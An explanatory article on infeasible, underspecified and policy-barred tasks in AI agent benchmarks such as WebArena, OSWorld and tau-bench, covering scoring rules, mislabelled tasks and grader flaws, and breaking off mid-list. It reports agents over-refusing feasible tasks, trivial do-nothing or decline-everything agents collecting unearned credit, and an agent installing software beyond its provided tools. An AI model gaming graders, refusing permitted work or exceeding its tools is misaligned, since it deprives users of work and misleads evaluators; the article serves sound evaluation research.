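# Impossible tasks, missing information and simulated users in AI agent benchmarks

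## Why would a benchmark include tasks that should not be completed?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a desktop or a database interface, to carry out a task for someone. An agent benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks with a method for scoring the results, and developers use it to compare agents and track their progress. In the usual setup, as described in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the agent receives a task, an environment and a set of tools. It then takes a series of actions, and the benchmark compares the outcome with the one its designers wanted.

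*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a well-known example, has 812 tasks set in working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop-management system. Each task starts with an instruction in ordinary English, such as to post a question on the forum asking whether one needs a car in New York. When the agent has finished that task, a program finds the newest post and checks that its address belongs to the New York forum and its text contains the words "a car in NYC". Such a program is called an outcome grader, which scores a run by its final state or answer, regardless of the steps taken. In 2023 the best agent, built on GPT-4, had a success rate (the share of tasks passed) of 14.41%, compared with 78.24% for computer science students on a sample of the tasks.

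Grading outcomes makes sense because most tasks can be completed in several valid ways, and a grader that accepted only one would fail competent agents. But when the expected result is missing, an outcome grader records a failure whether the agent gave up too early, crashed or correctly reported that the task was impossible. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) note in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that abstains (ends the task without acting) and to one that leaks the user's credit card details online during the task.

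A benchmark that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know" and a request for clarification, rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed this for question answering in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing has an expected score of *p* and abstaining scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software. They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, which is nine points at a threshold of 0.9. Answering then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The same researchers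 published the argument in *Nature* in May 2026, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The same calculation applies to agents. On an impossible task *p* is zero, so continuing and stopping both score zero. But an agent can seldom be certain that a task is impossible. Under completion-only scoring, an agent that stops by mistake loses a point it might have earned, and one that stops correctly earns nothing, so the best policy is never to stop. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call this incentive "compliance bias". One of their examples is AgentBench, whose database tasks compare the final table with a reference copy. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked first.

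How strongly real agents follow this incentive is an empirical question that the arithmetic alone cannot settle. The incentive would matter less if benchmarks were used only to measure agents. But developers also train agents in the same kind of environment, as the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out, and during training the agent learns to raise its score.

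Some benchmark designers have therefore added tasks whose right ending is to stop, and they give credit for stopping.

### Cannot, cannot yet, may not

Three different situations call for something other than going ahead.

An *infeasible* task is one that no sequence of actions can complete in the given environment. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay a bill when the payment tool is missing but all the neighbouring tools still work. The same instruction would be routine if the tool were restored, so whether a task is infeasible depends on both the instruction and the environment. The agent should declare the task impossible, preferably with the reason.

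An *underspecified* task is feasible, but its instruction leaves out something the agent needs. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian imagine a manager who tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus". The payroll tool requires an employee number, an amount and a justification, but the manager has not said which Sarah, how much or why. An agent that supplies these details itself makes those decisions for the manager. It should instead ask for exactly the details that are missing.

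Another type is the *policy-barred* request, which the tools would allow but the operator's written rules forbid. For example, a customer wants to change a non-refundable airline ticket, and the booking system would accept the change even though the airline's policy forbids it. The agent should refuse. Zhu and colleagues cite changes to non-refundable tickets as an example of "intentionally impossible" tasks. That usage is common in this literature, but it blurs a useful distinction, because an agent is able to complete a task that only a rule forbids, and would be wrong to do so.

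Scoring agents only on completion is flawed to a different degree in each situation. With the unpayable bill, it just gives the same score to an agent that honestly reports the problem and one that keeps trying in vain. With Sarah's bonus, it rewards a lucky guess. With the ticket, a grader that checked only whether the booking had changed would give full marks to an agent that broke the rule.

The tasks also call for different responses. An agent that declares Sarah's bonus impossible has failed at an easy task, and asking the passenger for more details will not make the ticket refundable. The same problem had come up earlier in research on question answering. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) criticized previous work for treating all unanswerable questions as one kind, and had legal experts sort 573 of them by cause. The experts judged 32% of the questions relevant to privacy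 policies to be vague or ambiguous. Of the relevant questions with clear wording, 95.7% asked about something that a privacy policy could reasonably be expected to cover but the policy in question did not. A system should ask a follow-up question when the wording is vague, but say that the answer is not there when the policy doesn't cover it.

Other papers categorize these tasks differently. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian have a category for steps that need the user's explicit approval, where the agent should state the consequences and wait for the user to agree. This differs from a request barred by policy, which stays barred even if the user approves. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eight scenarios, including conflicting instructions and tools that break midway through a task. It accepts either a refusal or a request for clarification as a correct stop, which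 simplifies scoring but doesn't test whether the agent chose the right one.

### Two ways to be wrong

Leave underspecified tasks aside for a moment. A task is then either feasible or not, and the agent either attempts it or declines it.

| | Agent attempts the task | Agent declines the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasible task** | Right decision, though the attempt may still fail | Error: false infeasibility |
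| **Infeasible task** | Error: pressing on with an impossible task | Right decision: a correct "this cannot be done" |

A benchmark made up entirely of feasible tasks tests only cases where declining is a mistake. Cheng and colleagues observe that existing agent benchmarks largely assume every task is feasible.

Infeasible tasks expose agents that carry on when they should stop. Cheng and colleagues call this error a "false continue" and measure it as the share of infeasible tasks on which the agent carries on. Sometimes the only harm is wasted effort, as the agent tries one tool after another for a goal it cannot reach. In a more harmful case, described by Liu and colleagues, agents are told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agents cancel first, then discover that no suitable seat exists and truthfully report that the rebooking failed, which leaves the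 traveller without a flight. Liu and colleagues therefore count an agent as having abstained on such a task only if it both withholds the critical action and says that it will not proceed, so stopping silently halfway does not count.

Agents also make the opposite error, false infeasibility, which means declaring a feasible task impossible. When Zhou and colleagues told agents in WebArena to stop if they believed a task was impossible, GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks.

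An agent that stops more often on impossible tasks may also stop more often on feasible ones, so neither error rate means much by itself. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested models on 120 scenarios in which some input, check or authorisation was missing, and on 24 in which everything was in order. A written instruction to pause in doubtful cases raised GPT-4o's rate of correct stops from 53.3% to 83.3%, but it also cut the number of legitimate requests the model carried out from 19 of the 24 to one. Twenty-four scenarios is a small sample, but a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Both rates can improve together, however. *HERA* (2026) generates matching feasible and infeasible tasks and uses an agent's failures on them to revise the software around the model. On unseen tasks, this raised correct abstention from 61.7% to 83.3% and completion of feasible tasks from 68.3% to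 76.7%. Both figures are needed to show that the agent had become better at telling the tasks apart, rather than just more likely to stop.

Requests that policy forbids fit into the bottom row of the table if "infeasible" is read as "not to be completed". Underspecified tasks need a third column for asking. An agent that attempts such a task immediately risks guessing wrong, while one that declines it gives up on a task it could have completed after asking one question.

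### The model: unanswerable questions

The idea of testing whether a system correctly refuses to answer is older than language-model agents. Zhou and colleagues included some "unachievable" tasks in WebArena and credit the idea to earlier work on reading comprehension, in which a system answers questions about a passage.

The work they cite is *Know What You Don't Know*, by Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018). It started from SQuAD, a popular reading test on which the best systems had overtaken the human score for exactly matching answers. Every SQuAD question had its answer in the passage, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most closely related to the question, without checking whether the passage supported it. To prevent this, Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that the passages did not answer.

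The questions had to be on topic, and the passage had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the right type. For example, one passage mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whale hunting and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A careless reader who is asked for the name of the 1937 treaty would answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

On these questions abstaining scored 1 and any other response scored 0. One leading design that had scored 85.8 on the old test (on F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer) scored 66.3 on the new one, where people scored 89.5. A system that abstained on every question would have scored 48.9, the percentage of unanswerable questions in the test set. When Rajpurkar and colleagues replaced the handwritten unanswerable questions with automatically generated ones, the best score was at least 15.4 points higher, which suggests that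 unanswerable questions test less when they are easy to recognize.

WebArena extends this idea from reading to acting. One of its tasks asks for the contact number of a shop whose website does not give one, and the expected answer is "N/A". Recognising that information is missing is harder for an agent than for a reader, who has the entire passage in view. An agent that has not found a phone number may just have looked on the wrong pages. Liu and colleagues note that an agent's mistake can also change the world it works in, whereas the worst result in a reading test is a wrong answer.

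### Someone has to answer

Infeasible tasks need no extra setup, because the run ends when the agent declares the task impossible. Underspecified tasks are more demanding, because if the agent asks "Which Sarah?" and nobody replies, the bonus is never paid and the outcome grader has nothing to check. A benchmark can end the run there and give credit for the question, as Liu and colleagues do, but this doesn't test whether the agent could have used the answer. Testing that requires someone to play the manager and reply.

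A person could play the user, and that may be the best choice for a small study, but it becomes harder as the number of runs grows. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advises running each task several times because a model's output varies between attempts. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than two dollars a run, which would not pay for much of a person's time. People also tire and phrase things differently from one day to the next, so two agents might not face the same test.

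A fixed script takes few resources and is perfectly repeatable, but it works only if the benchmark's author can predict the questions. For example, one agent might ask which Sarah the manager means, another might ask whether it's Sarah in accounts and whether $500 would be about right, and a third might ask for an employee number that the manager would have to look up.

A language model can reply to all three. Its instructions describe the person it plays, including what that person wants and knows, and it improvises the wording. Such a model is called a *simulated user*, and benchmarks that involve conversation usually use one. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes the airline part of τ-bench, a widely used customer-service suite, in which the agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. A simulated user adds a second language model to the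 test, and if that model gives the wrong date or volunteers a detail before the agent has asked, the error affects the agent's score.

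## How is an impossible task written, scored and checked?

WebArena and OSWorld (2024), which tests agents on a desktop computer, set the pattern for impossible tasks. Later designers have copied, repaired or dropped the idea. The weak point has been the labels that mark tasks as impossible, because it is hard to be sure that a task on a real computer can't be done.

### WebArena: "N/A" as the right answer

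Zhou and colleagues give three reasons why a user's request might be impossible on a website. The information may not be there, as with the shop that publishes no contact number, the user's account may not have permission for the action, or the website may lack the function. Permissions can matter because WebArena's user accounts have their own roles and histories, so a request that a shop's manager could carry out might be impossible for a customer.

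WebArena scores unachievable tasks the same way as tasks that ask for information. The grader compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, the two must be identical, the agent's answer must contain the reference, or a language model (GPT-4) must judge that they mean the same thing. For an unachievable task, the agent has to answer "N/A" or something equivalent. Zhou and colleagues included these tasks mainly to test whether agents avoid unfounded claims. An agent that makes up a phone number fails, and so does one that keeps browsing until it runs out of steps.

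Only about 36 of the 812 tasks (4.4%) are unachievable. This count is inferred from GPT-4's pass rates, which were 13.02% on achievable tasks, 44.44% on unachievable tasks and 14.41% overall. With so few unachievable tasks, each one changes an agent's score on that group by almost three percentage points.

WebArena's labels are easier to trust than those of most later benchmarks because its sites are closed. Researchers run copies of the sites on their own machines, with fixed contents and a script that restores the starting state. The number of pages is finite, so a patient person can establish whether the shop gives a phone number. Two people worked out the reference answer to each information question, and a third decided when they disagreed. Five computer science students also attempted a sample of the tasks and got every unachievable one right. They knew in advance that some tasks might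 be impossible, so their result shows only that people who are looking for such tasks can recognise them.

### OSWorld: an action for giving up

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to a whole computer. Agents use the mouse and keyboard of a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Ubuntu Linux to work in programs such as the LibreOffice office suite, the image editor GIMP, the media player VLC and the code editor VS Code. Many of the 369 tasks come from forums, tutorials and how-to sites, where people sometimes ask for a feature that the program no longer has or never had. The benchmark includes 30 such requests (8.1% of its tasks) as infeasible tasks.

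One advantage of taking impossible tasks from real users, rather than inventing them, is that the requests sound plausible, because someone once believed the requested feature existed. An agent cannot easily dismiss such a request on its wording alone.

An agent that considers a task infeasible reports this by choosing the action FAIL. Besides clicking and typing, it can also choose WAIT, or DONE if it considers the task finished. The run ends when the agent chooses DONE or FAIL, or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments. On a feasible task, the grader then inspects the files, settings or web page the agent has left behind and awards a score between 0 and 1. An infeasible task has no finished product to inspect, so the agent scores 1 if its last action is FAIL and 0 otherwise, as Xu, Jiang and colleagues explain in *AnyAct* (2026), which reuses part of OSWorld.

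This rule is easy to apply, but it scores only the last action. An agent could change a dozen settings while searching for the missing feature, choose FAIL, and get the same point as an agent that changed nothing. Another agent might correctly explain why the feature does not exist, then choose DONE and get no points. FAIL also comes without a reason, so the grader cannot distinguish an agent that knows the feature is missing from one that merely failed to find the right menu.

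The infeasible tasks are also very unevenly spread. Xu and colleagues counted them in seven of OSWorld's applications:

| Application | Tasks | Infeasible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (images) | 26 | 10 | 38% |
| VS Code (programming) | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| VLC (media) | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 1 | 7% |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 1 | 2% |
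| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 47 | 0 | 0% |

The remaining nine or so belong to the web browser, the operating system and tasks that span several programs. A third of all the infeasible tasks concern GIMP, so an agent's score on them depends heavily on how well it knows GIMP's menus. None of the Impress tasks are infeasible, so choosing FAIL on them is always a mistake, and OSWorld can't show whether an agent recognises impossible requests about slides.

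### How can anyone know that a task is impossible?

Showing that a task is infeasible is harder than showing that it is feasible, which takes only one success. It requires ruling out every possible way of doing the task, and failed attempts never fully do that because someone may later think of another way.

After someone on Xie and colleagues' team wrote a task, two other members reviewed it for feasibility and ambiguity, and then two people who had not written it tried to carry it out. The team spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the release. Such testing is good at finding broken tasks among those labelled feasible, but much worse at finding tasks wrongly labelled infeasible, because testers who try only the usual methods will miss an unusual solution and confirm the label.

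An OSWorld machine also allows far more possible solutions than a WebArena site, because it has an internet connection and a terminal where an agent can type commands and run its own programs. The research organisation Epoch AI examined every OSWorld task and estimated that an agent could complete about 15% of them using only the terminal, and that in another 30%, commands and scripts could replace much of the intended clicking. Its reviewers also saw the model Claude Sonnet 4 download software packages to help it fill in a spreadsheet, although its setup included no tool for running code. When an agent can install software, a claim that no sequence of actions will work has to account for any software it could download.

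Some tasks that OSWorld labelled infeasible turned out to be possible. In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, released a revised version after about ten people had spent two months on some 300 problems reported by OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and others. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the revision. One task asked for a change to the VS Code background that the program's own options could not produce, but agents made the change by installing an extension. In other tasks, agents used a second program to do what the first could not. XLANG Lab had not thought of either solution and had marked the tasks infeasible.

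The scoring was backwards on tasks like these. An agent that gave the user the background they had asked for got 0, and one that gave up got 1. Labeling a task infeasible assumes that there is no way to reach the right result. The announcement gives examples where this assumption was false, but it doesn't give the total number of wrong labels among the 30.

Other labels were doubtful because the instruction did not make clear whether the task had to be done inside one application or could be done anywhere on the machine. XLANG Lab gives the example of downloading an image, which is feasible on the machine as a whole but infeasible inside GIMP.

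The hardest case is a request to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth is unavailable. The agent should choose DONE if the user wants Bluetooth to be off, since it already is, but FAIL if the user wants the agent to operate the switch, since that is impossible. More testing would not help, because people can agree on the state of the machine and still disagree about what the instruction means. A helpful person would reply that the computer has no working Bluetooth, which neither DONE nor FAIL conveys.

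In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people agreed about feasibility most of the time, but less than about anything else they had to judge. Wang and colleagues divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals and hired trained annotators to label recordings of agents at work. For each step, the annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. A reviewer first labelled the same recording independently. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two people always agree. It was 0.847 for feasibility, compared with 0.940 for completion and 0.987 for identifying the subgoal.

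Language models did much worse at the same job. On macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the "feasible" and "infeasible" labels and has a maximum of 100, a second person scored 91.6 against the annotators' labels. The best model overall, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, scored 61.9, although it came close to people at recognising completed subgoals. More reasoning made it call subgoals infeasible less often, from 9.7% of cases with no reasoning to 5.1% with the most. The human figure was 15.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that it is often unclear whether a subgoal is feasible, since an option can seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. Benchmark designers cannot yet leave this check to a model, but people took between 5 and 20 hours to annotate one of these tasks.

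### "Using only built-in features"

When agents found solutions that the task designers had missed, XLANG Lab accepted some and ruled out others. It preferred to change the graders rather than the instructions, so that new scores would remain comparable with old ones. For instance, in one task the agent must join two tables, but the instructions don't specify how to handle the header rows, so the revised grader accepts any sensible result. Where an instruction's scope was unclear, XLANG Lab sometimes added a restriction such as "using only built-in features" or "without launching separate web browser".

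A restriction of this kind can make an infeasible label true again. If VS Code has no suitable background setting, changing the background with built-in features alone is impossible, even if an extension could do it. The restriction also makes the label much easier to check, because the designer only has to search one program's menus and settings.

But the restricted instruction is less realistic. Someone who wants a different background behind their code is unlikely to care whether it comes from a setting or an extension. The original request was valuable because a real user might have made it, and the added phrase is mainly there for grading. In ordinary use, an agent that finds and suggests the extension would be more helpful than one that reports the task as infeasible.

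The restriction also changes what the task tests. The agent could produce what the user asked for, but the user has ruled out the only way to do it, so the task becomes more like a request that a policy forbids. The wording may also give the answer away. If phrases like "using only built-in features" appear mostly in infeasible tasks, agents can learn to treat them as a signal to stop. Similarly, unanswerable questions were easier for reading systems to spot when they were generated automatically.

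A designer who controls the environment can avoid some of these difficulties. Cheng and colleagues, for example, make tasks infeasible by removing a tool that the agent needs, so they know from the start what is missing. This is harder on a general-purpose computer, where the agent can often reach the same result in several ways.

A correct label holds only for the environment in which someone checked it. Xu and colleagues took 198 OSWorld tasks, 21 of them infeasible, and gave agents 122 additional tools for operating the programs. They confirmed that the instructions and grading rules had not changed, which helps with comparing scores. But whenever someone adds tools to a benchmark, the infeasible labels need checking again, even if the wording of the tasks stays the same.

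### Leaving the impossible tasks out

*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves out all the OSWorld tasks marked infeasible. Of its 416 desktop tasks, 255 come from OSWorld, and the selection also excluded near-duplicates and tasks about the finer details of a single program.

Chen and colleagues objected that the infeasible tasks either had ambiguous descriptions or could be solved in an indirect, open-ended way. Their example is a request to convert a PowerPoint presentation to video and play it in VLC. An agent might save the slides as pictures, turn these into a video with another program, and play the result. Whether this is a success depends on what the user expects, such as whether the video should keep the animations and how long each slide should stay on screen. Rewriting such tasks as feasible ones would have required a grader for all the different videos an agent might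 produce. Keeping them as infeasible did not suit the design either, because Chen and colleagues ranked tasks by how independently an agent can pursue an achievable goal.

This reasoning is persuasive for the PowerPoint task but less so for the whole category. WebArena's request for a phone number is unambiguous, and even an ingenious agent cannot find the number on a closed site that does not contain it. Chen and colleagues could have kept the OSWorld tasks whose labels proved correct, though they would have had to check all 30.

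OS-MAP includes a FAIL action, even though its designers checked that the tasks can be completed. Agents are instructed not to choose FAIL lightly before making a reasonable attempt, but choosing it can never earn a point. An agent that ignored the action would lose time but no points. OS-MAP can therefore show whether an agent gives up too early, but not whether it would give up on an impossible task.

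### Feasible tasks that become impossible

A task can also become impossible after the benchmark is finished. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks rely on live websites, which their owners can change at any time. XLANG Lab found that speedtest.net had removed the option to export results as a file, which one task required. The car-rental site Budget.com had started asking visitors to prove they were human. Other sites blocked the benchmark machines' network addresses or refused visitors from certain countries. Booking tasks expired even sooner, because a date or place that was available when someone wrote the task might be gone when an agent attempted it.

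The labels stay the same after these changes. If an agent finds that the export option is gone and correctly chooses FAIL, it scores 0 because the task is still labelled "feasible". Anyone who relies on the labels will count this answer as false infeasibility. For the same reason, an unchanged agent's score can fall from one month to the next.

Sometimes a task can still be done but its grader no longer works. One OSWorld task asks for the cheapest hotel in New York City on TripAdvisor for the following weekend. The grader looks for certain elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass, even though an agent could still find the hotel. The agent would score 0 whatever it did, as in the speed-test case, even though giving up would be right in that case and wrong in this one.

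A task labeled "infeasible" can also become feasible over time. OSWorld restores its virtual machine from a saved copy, which fixes the versions of the installed programs but not what is available online. A new extension might therefore add the missing feature that made a task infeasible.

XLANG Lab responded by routing traffic through other network addresses where sites were blocking agents, replacing some websites with similar ones, and extending booking periods from four months to eight or more. It also marked tasks whose surroundings were likely to change. Each repair alters the test, however, and Epoch AI found that another 10% of the instructions had changed since the July 2025 revision. It warned that such corrections can make agents appear to improve if the old errors had made tasks needlessly hard or impossible.

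These accidental problems are at least as common as the deliberate ones. In the 361-task version that Epoch AI used, about 8% of tasks (29) were impossible by design, about 10% (36) relied on live websites, and about 10% had errors serious enough to make them invalid. Some of those errors, such as wrong reference answers or overly lenient graders, did not make the task impossible. But one task required unseen films from the "IMDB Top 30 list", and the reviewers could not work out which list it meant. An agent that pointed this out would have scored zero despite having a good case.

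### What the benchmarks of 2026 do

XLANG Lab excluded impossible tasks from OSWorld's successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). The new benchmark has 108 long tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Two annotators completed each task, and several leading agents attempted it. XLANG Lab revised tasks when these trials exposed problems, and discarded any that remained infeasible or ambiguous. It also ran its own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, so that changes to real sites could not affect the results.

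Some tasks in the benchmark still leave out information, but the agent can now get it by asking a simulated user. If the evidence for an expense claim is incomplete, for example, the user will supply the missing facts on request. Such a task might have been infeasible in the original OSWorld, but here it is underspecified. These tasks are rare, and only six of the 108 are labeled as situations in which the agent should ask the user. The grader compares the computer's final state with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Every task is solvable, so an agent gains nothing by declaring one impossible.

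In a long task, one step may be impossible while the rest can still be done, and a single FAIL action cannot handle this case. *OSWorld-Pro*, released three months later by a team at Nvidia, contains many such steps. For example, an instruction might require a menu option that does not exist in the machine's version of Linux. The annotators came across these unplanned obstacles while studying the recordings, and Wang and colleagues kept the tasks to see how agents would react.

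An agent passes one of these tasks if it completes all the subgoals the annotators considered feasible. Impossible subgoals do not count for or against it. This is fairer than failing an agent for something nobody could do, but an agent gets no credit for telling the user about the obstacle. Wang and colleagues separately report "infeasible persistence", the average number of steps an agent spends on an infeasible subgoal. Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.5 steps and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 39.8.

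Wang and colleagues interpret a low number of steps as quick recognition that the subgoal is infeasible. But Opus 5 also moved on after an average of 10.5 steps from feasible subgoals that it failed to complete, compared with 28.7 for Sonnet 5, so it may be quicker to abandon anything that is going badly, whether or not it is possible. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up on feasible subgoals after 8.2 steps and on infeasible ones after 17.8, whereas one would expect an agent that could tell them apart to give up on the infeasible ones sooner. These comparisons are rough because the subgoals may differ in other ways, such as how many menus there are to search.

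WebArena's original design is also still in use. *LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) compares agents in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic on six purpose-built websites, including a shop, a used-car market and a railway booking service. It has 600 tasks, each available in all five languages. Some are unachievable, and to pass these the agent must answer "N/A", whatever the language of the task.

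Monjur and colleagues also wrote impossible tasks that use pictures. In some, the agent receives a photograph of an item and has to find it on the site, but the shop does not stock it or the car has already been sold. The agent has to compare the photograph with what is on offer and conclude that nothing matches, so the correct answer is again "N/A". The team chose photographs of items that a text description would not be enough to identify. The labels are easy to verify because the team controls the database behind each site and restores it before every run, so a car that was sold when the task was written is still sold when the agent looks for it.

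## Can an agent collect the credit without judging the task?

An agent can answer "N/A" or choose FAIL on its first step. If the task is impossible, it earns the same point as an agent that searched carefully and found nothing. An agent that declined every task would therefore score exactly the share of infeasible tasks in the benchmark, and any agent that scores lower would have done better by declining them all.

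### The agent that always declines

OSWorld has 369 tasks, 30 of them infeasible, so an agent that always chose FAIL would score 8.1%. When Xie and colleagues released the benchmark in 2024, they tested models with four kinds of input: a screenshot, a text description of the screen, both together, or a screenshot with numbered labels on the buttons and menus. Of the 26 combinations of model and input, 21 scored below 8.1%, and the other five all used versions of GPT-4. The best agent that worked from plain screenshots scored 5.8%.

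Always choosing FAIL would earn a much higher score on some programs. Xie and colleagues grouped GIMP and VS Code together as "professional" software. By Xu and colleagues' later counts, 15 of the 49 tasks in this group are infeasible. An agent that always chose FAIL would score 31% on these tasks without attempting any of them, while the best model in 2024 scored 26.5%.

Xie and colleagues noticed that Gemini Pro, when it had only screenshots, tended to choose FAIL easily and stop trying, which earned it some undeserved passes. The model also had the best screenshot-only score, and it did best on professional software, where infeasible tasks are most common. Its tendency to give up may explain part of its lead. By contrast, GPT-4V, working from labelled screenshots, passed only five of the 30 infeasible tasks, so most of its 11.8% score came from tasks it completed.

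Suppose a share *q* of the tasks is infeasible. An agent that declines everything scores *q*, while one that attempts everything and completes a share *s* of the feasible tasks scores (1 − *q*)·*s*. Attempting everything scores higher only if *s* is greater than *q*/(1 − *q*), which is 8.8% for OSWorld. Agents have long since passed that level, so the score for declining everything no longer distorts the overall ranking.

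But the same reasoning applies to each task separately. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of completing a hard task and estimates an 8% chance that the task is impossible. If the benchmark gives a full point for a correct stop and deducts nothing for a wrong one, stopping has the higher expected score, even though the task is probably feasible. This scoring rewards agents for stopping whenever a task looks difficult, whereas completion-only scoring rewards them for never stopping.

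### WebArena's hint

Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023. Their instructions included an "unachievable hint", which told agents to stop if they believed a task was impossible. After noticing that GPT-4 often gave up too early, they removed the hint and ran the agents again.

With the hint, GPT-4 recognised 77.78% of the unachievable tasks, compared with 44.44% without it. But its success rate on achievable tasks fell from 13.02% to 8.63%, and its overall score fell from 14.41% to 11.70%.

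Few tasks were behind the change, since only about 36 of the 812 are unachievable. The results with the hint imply the same count, and every success rate that Zhou and colleagues report for agents on unachievable tasks is a whole number of thirty-sixths. Converted into tasks, the results for the two models that reasoned step by step before acting look like this:

| Agent | Achievable tasks passed (of 776) | Unachievable tasks passed (of 36) | Total |
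|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no hint | 101 | 16 | 117 |
| GPT-4, hint | 67 | 28 | 95 |
| GPT-3.5, no hint | 47 | 3 | 50 |
| GPT-3.5, hint | 50 | 21 | 71 |
| Always answers "N/A" | 0 | 36 | 36 |

With the hint, GPT-4 passed 12 more unachievable tasks but 34 fewer achievable ones, so its total fell to 95. Of those successes, 28 were on unachievable tasks, which make up less than a twentieth of the benchmark. GPT-3.5's total rose from 50 to 71, but 18 of the 21 extra passes were on unachievable tasks. It completed only three more achievable tasks, so someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the hint had made it much better at using websites. The one-sentence hint also cut GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 from 67 tasks to 24.

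GPT-4 correctly identified 77.78% of the impossible tasks, but it also called 54.9% of the feasible ones impossible, which is about 426 tasks. If both figures come from the same run, GPT-4 declared about 454 tasks impossible and was right on 28 of them, or 6%. Picking tasks at random would have been right 4.4% of the time, so a user would have learned almost nothing from GPT-4 calling a task impossible.

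Zhou and colleagues blamed the hint for most of the early stopping. Even without it, GPT-4 recognised 16 unachievable tasks and gave its reasons, whereas GPT-3.5 tended to make up answers, repeat invalid actions or run out of steps. The computer science students, who had also received the hint, recognised every unachievable task in their sample and still completed 77.30% of the achievable ones. Permission to stop therefore does little harm to someone who can tell achievable tasks from unachievable ones. GPT-4 mostly could not, and the hint just made it stop more often.

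### Credit for silence

On some benchmarks, an agent can get credit for declining a task without even saying that it declines. Zhu and colleagues found that the language model that grades WebArena's "N/A" tasks accepted an empty reply as correct.

The effect was much larger on τ-bench, the customer-service suite. In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that a do-nothing agent, which ends the conversation immediately, scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6.0% on the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

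τ-bench grades a run by comparing the final database with the expected one and, on some tasks, checking the agent's replies for required text. When a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. If the task requires no text either, an agent that does nothing passes. It gets the same point as a competent agent that looks up the booking, checks the fare rules and explains the refusal. The airline tasks are more vulnerable to this than the retail tasks because the airline policy has many grounds for refusal, such as fare class and timing.

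Repeating each task doesn't expose the problem. τ-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. Ordinary agents tend to score lower as *k* rises, because they make different mistakes each time. The do-nothing agent behaves identically in every run, so it scores 38% at every *k*.

Requiring some text doesn't help much either. Zhu and colleagues built a second trivial agent that replied with the entire contents of the database. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because the grader only checks that the required words appear somewhere in the reply.

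Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also tested the retail part of τ-bench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (September 2026). They gave the official grader an empty run, and the grader passed it on 5 of the 115 tasks (4.3%). The earlier 6.0% corresponds to seven tasks. Both teams describe the same mechanism, but neither explains the difference. The task files may have changed in the 14 months between the reports, or the teams may have counted slightly different things.

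Zhang and colleagues also found that the grader is good at checking what an agent has done. It gave full marks to a recorded successful run, and zero to copies of such runs in which the researchers had corrupted one database change or made the required answer wrong. The unearned credit comes only from tasks on which nothing is supposed to happen.

### When graders disagree about a refusal

A company whose agent serves real customers usually has no reference database to compare with. It may instead use a language model to grade each conversation. The grade can then depend on more than the final state, including whether the agent looked anything up and what it told the customer.

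To find out whether model judges and benchmark graders reach the same verdicts, Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 conversations on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agents were GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini. Im scored every conversation in four ways:

- The benchmark's own grader compared the final database and required actions with the reference solution.
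- A model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and the record of tool calls.
- The same judge read them together with the company's policy.
- A simple rule checked whether the agent had changed the database and whether the task called for a change.

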